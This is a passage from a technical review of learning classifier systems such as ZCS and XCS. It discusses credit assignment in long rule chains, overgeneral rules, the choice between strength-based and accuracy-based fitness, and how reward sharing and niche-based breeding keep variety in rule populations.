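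They then varied the corridor's length from 6 to 14 cells, with ten runs of 10,000 trials at each length and a random starting cell for each trial. There were no problems at six cells. At nine, performance dipped occasionally, and beyond eleven, the worst stretches were worse than a random walk. At 14, average performance was very rarely close to optimal. One run in a 13-cell corridor reached near-optimal performance but later performed worse than random for about 500 trials.

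The main causes lay in how ZCS bred and deleted its rules. In the 14-cell corridor, every trial passes through the cell next to the food, but only one in 14 starts in the farthest cell. Rules for the nearest cell also receive about 85 times as much reward as rules for the farthest. These rules reproduce more, and their copies replace the weak rules for distant cells. The genetic algorithm also replaces rules quickly. Under perfect play a trial lasts 7.5 steps on average, so at Cliff and Ross's settings the algorithm makes nearly 190 replacements in 100 trials.

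When a distant cell loses its last matching rule, ZCS creates one with a random move, which is correct one time in eight. If the move is wrong, the creature repeats it until the rule becomes weak enough for ZCS to create another. This can ruin a trial, but it doesn't explain a collapse lasting hundreds of trials, because the creature can't reach the food until every cell on its way has a rule that makes the right move.

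Cliff and Ross traced the longer collapses to overgeneral rules, whose conditions cover cells that need different moves. The second and seventh cells from the food look much alike, but the creature must go south from one and north from the other. A rule that has grown strong in the second cell can also match the seventh, where it overrides the weak correct rule. When Cliff and Ross trained a population of rules on only the four cells nearest the food and then tested it in an 18-cell corridor, it strongly favoured wrong moves in eight of the 14 cells it had never visited.

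Well-trained populations also collapsed in an open space with one obstacle as a landmark, so the grid itself was not the cause. In this space, the creature chose a new direction only when its view changed or it hit something. Its rules often sent it back and forth between two neighbouring zones on the way to the reward. Each crossing counted as a step, so a short journey could still produce a long chain.

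Cliff and Ross did not vary the settings of ZCS, so their results may not hold for other settings. Bull reports that later studies found ZCS can perform optimally on several well-known test problems but is particularly sensitive to some of its parameters.

### Small payments and a fixed error tolerance

Cliff and Ross expected Wilson's next system, XCS, to do better because it breeds rules by the accuracy of their predictions instead of by strength. A correct rule far from the food can then score as well as one beside it. But XCS treats a rule as accurate when its average error is below a fixed tolerance, which becomes very lenient where payoffs are small. Drugowitsch and Barry (2005), in *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, set the tolerance at 0.01 for a reward of 1, equivalent to 10 for a reward of 1,000.

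With a reward of 1,000 and a discount of 0.71, the correct move is worth about 33 ten steps before the rewarded one and about 23 eleven steps before. A rule that covers both cells, and acts in them equally often, settles on a prediction of 28. It is wrong by only about 5 each time, so XCS accepts it as accurate. A rule that covered the last two moves in the same way would predict 855, the average of 1,000 and 710. Its error would be 145, and XCS would reject it.

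The blurring does harm when the rule's move is right in only one of the cells. Suppose the move is correct ten steps back, but eleven steps back it walks the creature into a tree, which wastes a step and makes the move worth only about 16 there. The rule's prediction settles around 24.5, within about 8 of both values, so the rule still passes. In the cell eleven steps back, the correct rule predicts only 23, so a program that picks the highest prediction sends the creature into the tree.

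Barry (2003) reports in *Limits in Long Path Learning with XCS* that XCS has difficulty even in simple environments with moderately delayed rewards. To address this, he made the tolerance proportional to the payoff each rule receives. If the tolerance were 1 per cent of payoff, a rule that predicts 24.5 would have to be accurate to within about 0.25. In his first results, XCS learned longer chains with this change. Drugowitsch and Barry also describe work by Butz, Goldberg and Lanzi, who weighted each update by the rule's fitness. With random starting positions and a low tolerance, their version of XCS found the optimal predictions in Cliff and Ross's corridor, so passing reward back one step at a time can work in a long chain.

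### Shortening the path that credit takes

In 1987 Rick Riolo tried adding bridging rules, which span a whole chain. Because such a rule is active at both ends, it can collect reward at the end of one trial and pass it to the first rule on the next, however long the chain is. Drugowitsch and Barry say these rules speed up the flow of reward. Grefenstette notes that earlier classifier systems had struggled with chains about as long as his eight-step ones unless they had specially designed bridges. Designing a bridge requires knowing where the chain begins and ends, so the designer has to solve part of the problem by hand. A bridging rule also receives payment for being active at the right time, as a free-riding rule does, and is useful only for the payment it passes back.

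Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, proposed organising behaviour into modules so that no payment chain has to be long. Grefenstette illustrates the idea with a restaurant. Entering, getting a table and eating form one chain, and finding the door and opening it form another, at a lower level. A task of 100 steps could consist of ten modules of ten steps each, with no chain longer than ten. Wilson wanted the system to develop these modules itself, so it would have to find good boundaries between them, much as profit sharing needs good boundaries between episodes.

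Liepins et al. (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, combined the bucket brigade with backwards averaging and with chunking, which groups rules into larger units. They got better results on simple mazes, though their experiments were limited. *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems* uses chunking to address the "locality/globality dilemma", in which the bucket brigade needs less memory and less peak computation, but profit sharing typically performs clearly better.

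Profit sharing has its own drawback, because it rewards rules that did not help as well as those that did. Suppose the creature in the corridor walks into a tree, then makes the correct move and eventually reaches the food. Grefenstette's formula moves the strength of both rules towards the full 1,000, even though the first only wasted a step. The useless rule's strength drops only if it also acts in episodes that end badly, and in the corridor every completed episode ends at the food. Under ZCS's discounted update, the wasted move would be valued at 71 per cent of the correct one.

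Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two. Each rule keeps a fading record of how recently it acted, and every new prediction error adjusts all the recently active rules, the latest ones most. Drugowitsch and Barry added traces to XCS and tested the modified system in a world where the shortest path to the reward took seven steps. When they supplied the ideal rules and turned off the creation of new ones, traces sped up learning. When XCS had to find its own rules, traces helped at first, but by the time standard XCS had settled on the best path, the version with traces was performing worse.

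Overgeneral rules were again responsible. In one episode that Drugowitsch and Barry examined, a single rule covered two states at different distances from the reward and predicted too much for the earlier one. Standard XCS would have corrected only that rule. With traces, the correction also lowered the predictions of the rules that had acted before it, most of which were already too low, and six of the seven state predictions got worse. With fewer wildcards, XCS with traces learned faster than standard XCS. But if there are too few wildcards, the population fills with narrow rules, and the program keeps deleting and recreating them. The right number depends on how far the ideal rules generalise, which a designer seldom knows in advance.

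## Rules that earn well on average but act wrongly in some cases

An overgeneral rule can do harm even when reward is immediate. If it earns enough where its action is right, it can outbid the correct rule where its action is wrong. Tim Kovacs calls such a rule a strong overgeneral. *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (2001) describes these rules as the Achilles' heel of traditional Michigan-style systems.

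### How the wrong rule wins

Suppose a system meets two states equally often. Its sensor reads 0 in one and 1 in the other, and each decision brings an immediate reward.

| State | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Strength here means a rule's average payoff, and bids are proportional to it. Rule #:1 takes action 1 in both states, earning 0 in state 1 and 1,000 in the other. If the program tries it equally often in each, its strength settles at 500. The correct rule for state 1 is 1:0, whose strength settles at 100. In state 1, a program that accepts the highest bid picks #:1 every time and earns nothing. Holland's lottery would pick #:1 five times in six.

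Holland's formula lowers the bids of rules with wildcards, but this helps only for a while. If #:1 had a longer condition with some fixed digits, its strength would rise until its bid matched its average income, as D's did in the toy machine, and it would still end up bidding 500 against a bid of 100.

The genetic algorithm then makes the damage permanent. It is five times as likely to select #:1 as 1:0 for breeding, and if it deletes rules in proportion to the reciprocal of strength, it is five times as likely to delete 1:0 as #:1. Once the last copy of 1:0 is gone, no rule proposes the right action in state 1. The system now acts wrongly half the time, but it still averages 500 per decision, only 9 per cent below the 550 a perfect system would average.

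If the correct action in state 1 also paid 1,000, rule 1:0 would outbid #:1 by two to one. Rule #:1 would have the same condition, action and strength as before, and would make the same mistakes if it acted. Whether it is a *strong* overgeneral depends on what the correct rule earns. If p is the share of its cases in which its action is right, it outbids the correct rule when

p × reward where right + (1 − p) × reward where wrong > correct rule's reward

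Suppose one rule earns 1,000 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, while a competing rule always earns 100. The first rule earns more on average if it is right in more than 10 per cent of its cases, so it can be wrong in 89 per cent of them and still be chosen over the second.

### Bias in the rewards

*Strength or Accuracy?* (Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues, 2000) traces strong overgenerals to biased reward functions. The reward function in the example is biased because the right action earns ten times as much in one state as in the other. If every right action earned the same amount and every wrong action earned less, a rule that was sometimes wrong would always earn less on average than one that was always right, so strong overgenerals could not exist.

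In a one-step task, the designer can often arrange this by giving the same reward for every correct answer, but there may be good reasons not to. Suppose a designer wants a factory inspection system to take dangerous faults seriously, and so rewards it 1,000 for catching one and only 100 for passing a sound part. If 15 per cent of the parts are faulty, a rule that reports a fault every time averages 150. It therefore outbids the correct rule for sound parts, which averages 100, and the system learns to reject every part.

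In a sequential task, an action's value depends on the rewards that can follow it, so the designer does not choose most of the payoffs. Kovacs and colleagues show that these values are biased in any non-trivial sequential task. In Cliff and Ross's corridor, for example, ZCS's discount of 0.71 makes the correct move worth 710 in the second cell from the food but only 128 in the seventh. A wrong move that wastes a step in the seventh cell is worth 0.71 × 128, or about 91. A rule that is correct in the second cell and wrong in the seventh therefore averages about 400, three times the value of the correct move in the seventh.

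Removing the discount would make the right moves equally valuable, but a move into a tree would then be worth as much as a move towards the food, as long as the creature eventually reached it.

*Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (Kovacs, 2004) analyzes an extremely simplified classifier system, so its results are qualitative. They show which rewards allow strong overgenerals to exist, but not how often these rules take over a working population.

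### Scoring rules by accuracy

Wilson's XCS of 1995 replaced strength with three numbers. The prediction p estimates the payoff a rule will receive, the error ε estimates how far off that prediction usually is, and the fitness F determines how likely the rule is to breed. Bull sets out the update in five steps, which the program applies to every rule in the action set after a reward:

1. Move the error towards the latest miss: new ε = ε + β × (|reward − p| − ε).
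2. Move the prediction towards the reward: new p = p + β × (reward − p).
3. Calculate the accuracy κ. If ε is below the tolerance ε0, κ = 1. Otherwise κ = α(ε0/ε)^ν.
4. Divide κ by the total accuracy of all the rules in the action set. The result is the rule's relative accuracy, κ′.
5. Move the fitness towards it: new F = F + β × (κ′ − F).

For its first few updates, a new rule's fitness is the plain average of its relative accuracies so far. In sequential tasks, the discounted value of the best action on the next step replaces an immediate reward.

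The constants α and ν set how steeply accuracy falls once the error exceeds the tolerance. With α at 0.1, ν at 5 and a tolerance of 10, the possible rules in the two-state example settle at these values:

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0:1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1:0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1:1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| #:0 | 50 | 50 | 0.00003 |
| #:1 | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |

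XCS estimates the payoff of each action by averaging the predictions of the rules that propose it, weighted by fitness, and picks the action with the highest estimate. In state 1, rules 1:1 and #:1 both propose action 1. Nearly all the weight falls on 1:1, which predicts 0, so the estimate for action 1 is close to 0. The estimate for action 0 is 100, so XCS picks action 0. On learning trials, which are usually half of all trials, it picks an action at random instead.

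In XCS, 0:1 and 1:1, the accurate rules for action 1, displace #:1 from the population. Rule #:1 never competes with 1:0 over fitness because they are in different action sets. Rule 1:1 survives even though it always takes the wrong action. A strength-based system would soon delete it for earning no reward, but XCS keeps it because it correctly predicts zero reward.

This is why XCS can no longer use one number for both purposes. It has to breed rules by fitness and choose actions by prediction. If it bred rules by prediction, 1:1 would disappear, and the only estimate left for action 1 in state 1 would be #:1's 500. If it chose actions by fitness, 1:1 and 1:0 would tie, since both are perfectly accurate.

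According to Bull, Frey and Slate had already separated two such numbers in 1991. They had struggled to balance taxes and bid adjustments in a letter-recognition system, so they gave each rule one score for how often its bids were correct and another for how often it was correct when chosen. The new system used the first score for bidding and breeding and the second for deletion. It performed about as well as the old one but was easier to tune.

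XCS also favors broad rules over equally accurate narrow ones by giving them more chances to reproduce, without a bonus for wildcards. Wilson later changed the genetic algorithm to pick parents from the current action set, and a rule that matches more inputs belongs to more action sets. If action 1 earned a reward of 1,000 in both states, #:1 would be as accurate as 0:1 and 1:1 and would get twice as many chances to reproduce as either, so it would gradually replace both. In the original example, #:1 is inaccurate, so the extra chances do not help it.

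The drawback is a larger population. Two rules, 0:1 and 1:0, are enough to act correctly in the example, but XCS maintains four. The extra two record what the poorer actions earn. In the 2000 paper, Kovacs and colleagues see an apparent advantage for accuracy-based fitness in deciding when the system should explore and when it should use what it has learned.

### Getting the accuracy formula right

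The formula in step 3 differs from the one Wilson published in 1995. *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins* (Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, 2011) describes three versions of the formula. The first, which Wilson never published, gave every rule whose error exceeded the tolerance the same low accuracy, whether that error was 20 or 500, so the genetic algorithm had no guidance for improving poor rules.

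In the 1995 version, accuracy fell exponentially with error. Wilson found that this barely distinguished between small errors, which are common early in a long chain, where discounting makes all the predictions small. By mid-1998 he had switched to the power formula. With ν at 5, halving an error above the tolerance always multiplies accuracy by 32. Under the exponential version, with a tolerance of 10 and accuracy falling to 0.1 at an error of 20, halving an error from 24 to 12 multiplies accuracy by about 16, while halving it from 200 to 100 multiplies accuracy by ten billion. The change doesn't affect errors below the tolerance, so XCS would still accept the rule in the previous section that blurred two distant cells together.

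Kovacs and colleagues also show that choosing which rules to breed by accuracy alone favours the most accurate rules too weakly. They studied UCS, a relative of XCS for tasks in which the program is given the correct answer after each attempt. A rule's fitness in UCS is the fraction of cases it classifies correctly, raised to the power ν. A rule that is always right is only 1.1 times as accurate as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, but with ν at 10 it is 2.9 times as fit. On a standard logic problem with 11 binary inputs, UCS never improved on its starting performance with ν at 5, but reached 100 per cent on the training cases with ν at 10 or more.

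### Overgeneral rules in XCS

Pier Luca Lanzi points out that relative accuracy gives high fitness to a rule that is the only one to apply in some situation, even if the rule is inaccurate. Suppose 1:1 is missing from the population in the two-state example. In state 1, #:1 is then the only rule for action 1, so its relative accuracy there is 1. In state 0, its relative accuracy is almost zero because 0:1 is present. If #:1 acts equally often in both states, its fitness stays around a half and it keeps reproducing. XCS predicts 500 for action 1 in state 1 and makes the same mistake as a strength-based system.

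The genetic algorithm can repair this. If it copies #:1 and mutates the # to 1, the result is 1:1, which soon takes over nearly all the fitness in that action set. Until then, a designer has to check the error of #:1 to tell that it is inaccurate, because its fitness alone doesn't show this.

A more lasting failure arises when payoffs vary more in some states than in others. Kovacs shows that such differences can produce fit overgenerals, overgeneral rules that score well on accuracy. XCS can't tell whether a rule's error comes from an overly broad condition or from randomness in the reward. Suppose state 0 is steady and state 1 is noisy:

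| State | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, steady | 300 | 400 |
| 1, noisy | 475 | 0 or 1,000, equally likely |

Action 1 is better in both states, since its reward averages 500 in the noisy one. Rule 1:1 correctly predicts that average, but every reward there differs from it by 500. Rule #:1 predicts 450, which is off by 50 in the steady state and by an average of 500 in the noisy one, so its overall error is 275. At ν = 5, this makes #:1 about 20 times as accurate as 1:1, and it receives about 95 per cent of the relative accuracy when both rules apply in the noisy state.

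Even after allowing for #:1's low score in the steady state, XCS estimates that action 1 earns about 455 in the noisy state. Action 0 reliably earns 475 there, so XCS picks action 0 and loses 25 per decision on average. A system that followed the strongest rule would correctly choose action 1, because 1:1 has a strength of 500 and #:1 only 450.

Rule #:1 recommends the best action in both states here, so it isn't a problem in a strength-based system. It does harm in XCS because it predicts the same payoff for two states with different payoffs. Kovacs and colleagues argued in 2001 that the two approaches need separate definitions of overgenerality, because strength-based systems are meant to find the best actions, while systems like XCS are meant to predict the payoff of every action.

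Kovacs compared XCS with SB-XCS, a strength-based version of it. Strong overgenerals are fit in SB-XCS but not in XCS, and the rules he designed to be fit overgenerals in XCS are not fit in SB-XCS. The strength-based weakness is more serious because almost any sequential task has the bias that causes it, whereas XCS's weakness arises only when the randomness of rewards differs enough between states.

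### The case for shared strength

Bull and Hurst, in *ZCS Redux* (2002), objected that Kovacs's comparison had left out reward sharing. In ZCS, the members of the action set divide each payment equally, so a rule's income depends on how many others propose the same action. (The same mechanism helps to keep different kinds of rules alive.)

In the first two-state example, suppose the population has 100 copies of 0:1 and ten copies of 1:0. Each copy of 0:1 receives 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10, and each copy of 1:0 receives 100 ÷ 10 = 10. If the genetic algorithm adds one copy of #:1, it receives about 10 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, for an average of about 5. That makes it half as strong as 1:0, whereas without sharing it was five times as strong. The large reward in state 0 no longer makes up for its mistakes in state 1, because that reward is split among 101 rules.

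However, sharing takes time to work. If the population has only one copy each of 0:1, 1:0 and #:1, the overgeneral rule #:1 receives 500 in state 0 and averages 250, which makes it 2.5 times as strong as 1:0. The correct rule 1:0 has to survive until enough copies of 0:1 share the reward in state 0 to weaken #:1.

Bull and Hurst tested the idea with equations that track the expected number of each kind of rule in a population of 400. They left out crossover and mutation. Their task had one binary input, two actions and the following rewards:

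| Input | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 1,000 |

Rule #:0 averages 1,504 and should outbid 1:1, the correct rule for input 1. Without sharing, the whole population converged on 0:0. With sharing, 0:0, 0:1, 1:1 and #:1 all survived with equal strength, and #:0 did not take over. Bull and Hurst call this result optimal on average because, for each input, the most rules proposed the best action. "Optimal" is too generous, since the program would still take the poorer action on input 0 about one time in four. When strengths are equal, the lottery chooses actions in proportion to the number of rules proposing them, and sharing tends to make those numbers proportional to payoff.

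The result also depended on the size of the reward for the wrong action. When Bull and Hurst raised that reward on input 1 from 8 to 800, #:0 took up more of the population than any correct rule for that input. Because rules share rewards, a rule can earn more from 800 for the wrong action, split among few rules, than from 1,000 for the right action, split among many.

The first model assumed that strengths adjust instantly. Bull and Hurst then added ZCS's gradual updates and its tax on matching rules that propose actions other than the one chosen. With a learning rate β of 0.2, the population solved the altered task, converging on 0:0 and 1:1 after #:0 surged early on. With β at 0.8, #:0 again outnumbered the correct rules for input 1. The lower rate succeeded even when the population began with 398 general rules and one copy of each specific rule. But in a two-step task whose ideal solution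 was a general rule, both rates worked, and the higher rate gave that rule a larger share of the population.

Bull and Hurst also changed the rewards after the population had settled. When they swapped the rewards for 0:0 and 1:1 in the original task, the model adjusted in about 500 rounds of breeding, because both rules were already common. When they instead swapped the rewards for 0:0 and 1:0, it took about 5,000 rounds, because 1:0 had almost disappeared. XCS would have kept 1:0 as an accurate rule with a prediction of 8, and would only have had to revise two predictions. By their reasoning, though, XCS would have no significant advantage after the first swap, where it would have to break up #:1 because action 1 no longer earned the same reward for both inputs. They did not run XCS on either change.

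### Results in the mazes

Bull and Hurst then ran ZCS itself, with crossover and mutation, in three mazes that critics had used to judge it. They measured performance as the average number of steps to food, over ten runs of 10,000 trials each. For a further 2,000 trials, they turned off breeding and had ZCS always take the action whose rules had the most total strength.

| Maze | Best possible | Wilson's settings | New settings, still breeding | New settings, breeding off |
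|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open grid (Woods1) | 1.7 | about 3 | about 1.9 | optimal |
| 18-cell corridor (Woods14) | 9.5 | suboptimal | about 20 | optimal |
| Two identical-looking cells, one memory bit (Woods101) | 2.9 | 3.5, breeding off | close to optimal | near-optimal |

In the open grid, ZCS with Wilson's settings also improved when breeding stopped, but only to 2.3 steps. So both the better settings and the change in how the program chose actions mattered.

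The corridor result challenges Cliff and Ross's explanation for the collapses they saw. Bull and Hurst found that the rules for the best move were about equally strong in every cell, while the number of rules per cell fell with distance from the food, as their model of sharing predicted. They also raised the chance of a wildcard from 0.33 to 0.8. This should have filled the population with overgeneral rules, but performance hardly changed. They concluded that the earlier failures came from unsuitable settings that disrupted sharing, rather than from overgeneral rules as such.

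The evidence supports this only in part. Bull and Hurst doubled the population to 800 rules and also raised β from 0.2 to 0.8, so their corridor test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better sharing and how much from having more room for rules about distant cells. They also got the optimal result after switching off breeding, which Cliff and Ross had identified as the process that displaced those rules. With breeding on, the creature took about twice as many steps as necessary, which is still a large improvement on a system that could do worse than a random walk.

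The successful settings also differed from maze to maze. The open grid used a β of 0.8 and a discount of 0.02, which cuts credit to a fiftieth after one step and would erase nearly all of it in a long corridor. The corridor kept Wilson's discount of 0.71. The memory maze used 0.4 for both β and the discount, with more frequent breeding and five times as much mutation. Bull and Hurst leave open how hard ZCS is to tune in general. They could work out the best possible score for these mazes in advance, but a designer who cannot do so may not know when tuning has succeeded.

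XCS needed adjustment in the corridor too. Bull and Hurst report that Lanzi got it down to about 250 steps by changing its settings and making it explore less. It reached the optimum only when he added an operator that replaced wildcards in inaccurate rules with fixed digits. In 2004, two years after *ZCS Redux*, Kovacs still described strong overgenerals as the Achilles' heel of strength-based systems.

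*Tournament selection in zeroth-level classifier systems based on average reward reinforcement learning* (2016), a later defence of strength, uses a method called R-learning to make ZCS maximise average reward per step instead of discounted reward. Each step between an early move and the goal then subtracts a fixed amount from the move's value instead of shrinking it by a constant percentage. The modified ZCS performed optimally or nearly so in large sequential problems.

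### Noisy rewards

The strongest evidence that accuracy is not always the better measure comes from tasks with random rewards. Stone and Bull (2003), in *Comparing learning classifier systems for continuous-valued online environments*, tested ZCS and XCS on artificial tasks with real-valued inputs. Each condition specified a range for each input instead of a string of digits. Both systems chose actions by lottery, and every action counted towards the score, so XCS could not explore in separate, unscored trials. Stone and Bull (2005) compared the systems again in *Comparing XCS and ZCS on noisy continuous valued environments*, which Bull cites as showing that ZCS outperforms XCS in some classes of noisy task.

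Kovacs's analysis of variance suggests one reason. In the first two-state example, suppose every reward is randomly 300 higher or lower than the amount in the table. Rules 0:1 and 1:1 then have an average error of 300, even though their predictions are right, while #:1 still has an error of 500. The noise reduces the accuracy gap between #:1 and either of these rules from a factor of about three billion to only 13, so XCS takes longer to remove #:1. The noise doesn't change the average payoffs, so #:1 gains no such advantage under ZCS.

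## How rule populations lose variety and what keeps it

A program has to keep every kind of rule the task needs, regardless of how it scores its rules. A genetic algorithm does not do this by default, and it can remove correct rules only because others receive more reward.

### How one rule takes over

Suppose a task has two equally common kinds of input, each needing its own rule. Rules U and V each match only one kind and respond to it correctly, but U earns 300 whenever it acts and V earns 100. The population starts with 50 copies of each. In every generation, the program replaces all 100 rules with new copies, drawn in proportion to payoff. A copy of U is three times as likely to reproduce as a copy of V, so the ratio of U to V triples each generation.

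| Generation | Copies of U | Copies of V | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 96.4 | 3.6 | 27 to 1 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 81 to 1 |

After a fifth generation, the expected number of copies of V is 0.4. The average payoff per rule has risen from 200 to almost 300, but once V is gone, the system has no answer for half its inputs, and its average reward per input falls from 200 to 150.

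Even with equal payoffs, the population would still lose variety, only more slowly. The program draws each generation at random, so the number of copies of each rule changes by chance, and a rule that reaches zero can't come back by copying. In a population of 100 rules split evenly between two equally good kinds, this genetic drift eliminates one kind after about 140 generations on average.

CS-1's population tended to converge on one rule. To limit this, the program bred the rules for its two actions separately. According to Bull, each new rule also replaced whichever of the oldest rules for the same action was most similar to it. But in a task that needs several unrelated rules for the same action, those rules would still compete with one another.

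### Sharing a niche's reward

Horn, Goldberg and Deb (1994), in *Implicit niching in a learning classifier system*, argue that the natural remedy is to make competing rules share rewards. If all copies of U split the 300 and all copies of V split the 100, a rule earns less as it becomes more common. The numbers stop changing when a copy of either rule earns the same amount:

300 ÷ copies of U = 100 ÷ copies of V

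U must therefore have three times as many copies as V. In a population of 100, U has 75 copies and V has 25, and each copy earns 4.

The population also returns to this split after a disturbance. With 90 copies of U and 10 of V, each U earns 3.3 and each V earns 10. As long as at least one copy of V survives, the copies of V together earn 100 of the total 400, so V makes up a quarter of the next generation on average.

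Chance can still remove V, but rarely. The probability that none of the 100 draws picks it is 0.75 to the power of 100, or about one in three trillion. In a population of ten rules, it would be about one in 18. The risk depends as much on the niche's share of the reward as on the size of the population. A niche that supplied only 1 per cent of the total reward would have a 37 per cent chance of losing all its rules in each generation in a population of 100, and about a one in 23,000 chance in a population of 1,000.

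Sharing therefore gives each niche rules in proportion to its payoff, which may not reflect how much the task depends on that niche. In Cliff and Ross's 14-cell corridor, the values of the correct moves add up to about 3,420, of which the farthest cell contributes only 12. Perfect sharing would give that cell one or two of the 400 rules, even if none went to wrong moves.

Horn and colleagues also show that reward sharing corresponds, component by component, to explicit fitness sharing, an older method in genetic algorithms. In that method, the program measures how similar candidates are and reduces the score of any candidate with many near neighbours. A classifier system doesn't need this measurement, because rules that match the same inputs automatically compete for the same reward. Researchers can therefore apply results about one method to the other.

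*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) surveys proofs about TwoMax, a test problem whose two best answers are a string of all zeros and a string of all ones. With explicit sharing and only two candidates, there is a better than even chance that both end up at the same answer. The expected time to find the other answer then grows at least as fast as n^(n/2), where n is the string length. With three or more candidates, the expected time to find both answers grows no faster than n log n for a fixed population size. TwoMax has no rules or rewards to divide, but the proofs confirm that sharing can fail when the population is too small.

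### When niches overlap

The calculation changes if some inputs match both U and V. Suppose U can still earn 300 in all and V 100, but 60 of each total comes from the same inputs. All 100 copies share that 60 equally, so it doesn't affect the balance. The ratio of U copies to V copies depends on what each rule earns from inputs the other doesn't match, which is 240 for U and 40 for V, so it settles at six to one.

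| Reward from inputs that both match | Copies of V at equilibrium | Chance of losing V in the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 in 3 trillion |
| 60 | 14 | 1 in 5 million |
| 90 | 4.5 | 1 in 105 |
| 100 | 0 | V dies out |

Horn (1997), in *The Nature of Niching*, studied pairs of niches and mapped the boundary between pairs that coexist and pairs in which one takes over. He found that the population quickly reached a stable mixture and kept it indefinitely, even with heavy overlap between the niches and severe selection. The population's ability to maintain both niches declined gradually as they overlapped more and their payoffs differed more.

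Explicit fitness sharing gives the same results as reward sharing only when niches do not overlap. Let s be the overlap between U and V, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In a population of 100 copies of U, each scores 300 ÷ 100 = 3. A lone V scores about 100 ÷ (100 × s), which is more than 3 only if s is below a third. Deb and Goldberg published the general condition in 1989, which is that the overlap must be smaller than the lower payoff divided by the higher one. *Supplemental information for Ecological Theory Provides Insights into Evolutionary Computation* shows that ecologists use an equivalent condition for two species, each of which must be able to increase when it is rare. Under reward sharing, V can increase when rare as long as it earns something on inputs that U doesn't match, although it may be too scarce to survive for long.

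Most tasks need more than two rules. Horn found that when three or more niches overlap, the equilibrium can take a lot of computation to calculate, and the genetic algorithm also has difficulty reaching it. He saw a possible advantage in this, since such an equilibrium might represent the solution to a hard problem. But it also makes the final mixture of rules hard for a designer to predict.

### Breeding within niches in XCS

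XCS keeps variety without relying on the size of rewards. After the program chooses an action for an input, the genetic algorithm picks both parents from the action set, which contains the rules that match the input and propose that action. It then deletes two rules from the whole population to make room for the offspring. A rule's chance of deletion is proportional to the average size of the action sets it belongs to, so crowded niches lose more rules. Lashon Booker's GOFER system of 1982 had already restricted parents to the current match set.

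Butz, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Problem Solution Sustenance in XCS* (2007), work out the effect with a simplified model that has one birth and one deletion per step and deletes rules uniformly at random. Suppose a niche holds k of the N rules and its turn to breed comes with probability p. Its size changes as follows:

- It gains a rule with probability p × (1 − k/N), when it breeds and the deletion falls elsewhere.
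- It loses a rule with probability (1 − p) × k/N, when another niche breeds and the deletion falls here.

The probabilities of gaining and losing a rule are equal when k = pN, so a niche that breeds half the time settles at half the population. In the example without overlap, U and V would have 50 copies each, regardless of their payoffs of 300 and 100. If U had 80 copies, it would gain one on 10 per cent of steps and lose one on 40 per cent.

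Butz and colleagues conclude from the model that a population that keeps evolving will lose rules it needs unless a kind of rule that becomes scarce either breeds more or is deleted less often. Reward sharing makes scarce kinds breed more, while XCS deletes them less often.

Reward sharing also requires rule strengths to adjust quickly when the number of copies of a rule changes. If the copies of V double from 25 to 50, each receives 2 instead of 4. With a learning rate of 0.2, a copy's strength is still 3.6 after one reward, so V is selected for reproduction almost as if it still had only 25 copies. With a rate of 0.8, the strength falls to 2.4. Butz and colleagues suggest that this need for quick adjustment may explain the high learning rates in Bull and Hurst's ZCS experiments.

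Bull showed in 2005 that breeding only within niches can disrupt reward sharing in a system similar to ZCS, so a designer can't simply combine the two methods. A likely reason is that a scarce rule's higher reward no longer leads to extra births in its niche.

### Why general rules spread

Breeding within action sets also gives broad rules their advantage over equally accurate narrow ones. Researchers call this set pressure.

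In a task where action 1 earns 1,000 whether the input is 0 or 1, a population might start with ten copies each of 0:1, 1:1 and #:1. On either input, #:1 makes up half the action set, alongside 0:1 or 1:1, so it gets half of all births despite being only a third of the population. If the program replaced the whole population at once each time, the ratio of #:1 to the two narrow rules combined would double each generation, rising from 0.5 to 4 in three generations. Replacing the narrow rules does no harm, because #:1 covers every input that they did.

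Butz and colleagues made the idea precise in 2004. If a fraction s of the symbols in a random population are fixed digits, then the fraction in an average action set is

s ÷ (2 − s)

A fixed digit matches a random input half the time, and a wildcard always does. Matching conditions therefore contain s/2 fixed digits for every 1 − s wildcards, and dividing s/2 by the sum of the two gives the formula. If half the symbols in the population are fixed, only a third of those in an action set are. The algorithm picks parents from the action sets but deletes rules from the whole population, so each round of breeding makes the population slightly more general.

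Mutation has the opposite effect when wildcards are common, because it turns many of them into digits. In the 2004 model, with a mutation rate of 4 per cent and no selection for accuracy, the two effects balance when only about 8 per cent of the symbols are digits and the rest are wildcards. Selection for accuracy stops most overgeneral rules from spreading, but it can act only on errors that XCS counts. A rule that treats two distant corridor cells as the same, with an error within the tolerance, breeds in both and tends to displace the correct rule for each.

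### How many rules a niche needs

Butz and colleagues tested their model of niche sizes on the 11-multiplexer, a standard problem. The first three digits of the input select one of the other eight, and the correct answer is the value of that digit. XCS needs 32 kinds of rule, one for each combination of eight positions, two values and two actions. It needs rules for both actions because it also keeps rules that accurately predict zero reward for a wrong answer. Each niche breeds one time in 32. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 problems at each population size, with and without a final 50,000 steps in which they turned off crossover and mutation.

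| Population | Predicted rules per niche | Measured, crossover and mutation off at the end | Measured, left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| 1,500 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

The shortfall in the last column comes mainly from mutation, which turns some offspring into rules that no longer belong to any of the 32 niches. Butz and colleagues adjusted the model for this and for the occasional choice of such a rule as a parent, and it again closely matched the sizes measured under XCS's original deletion method.

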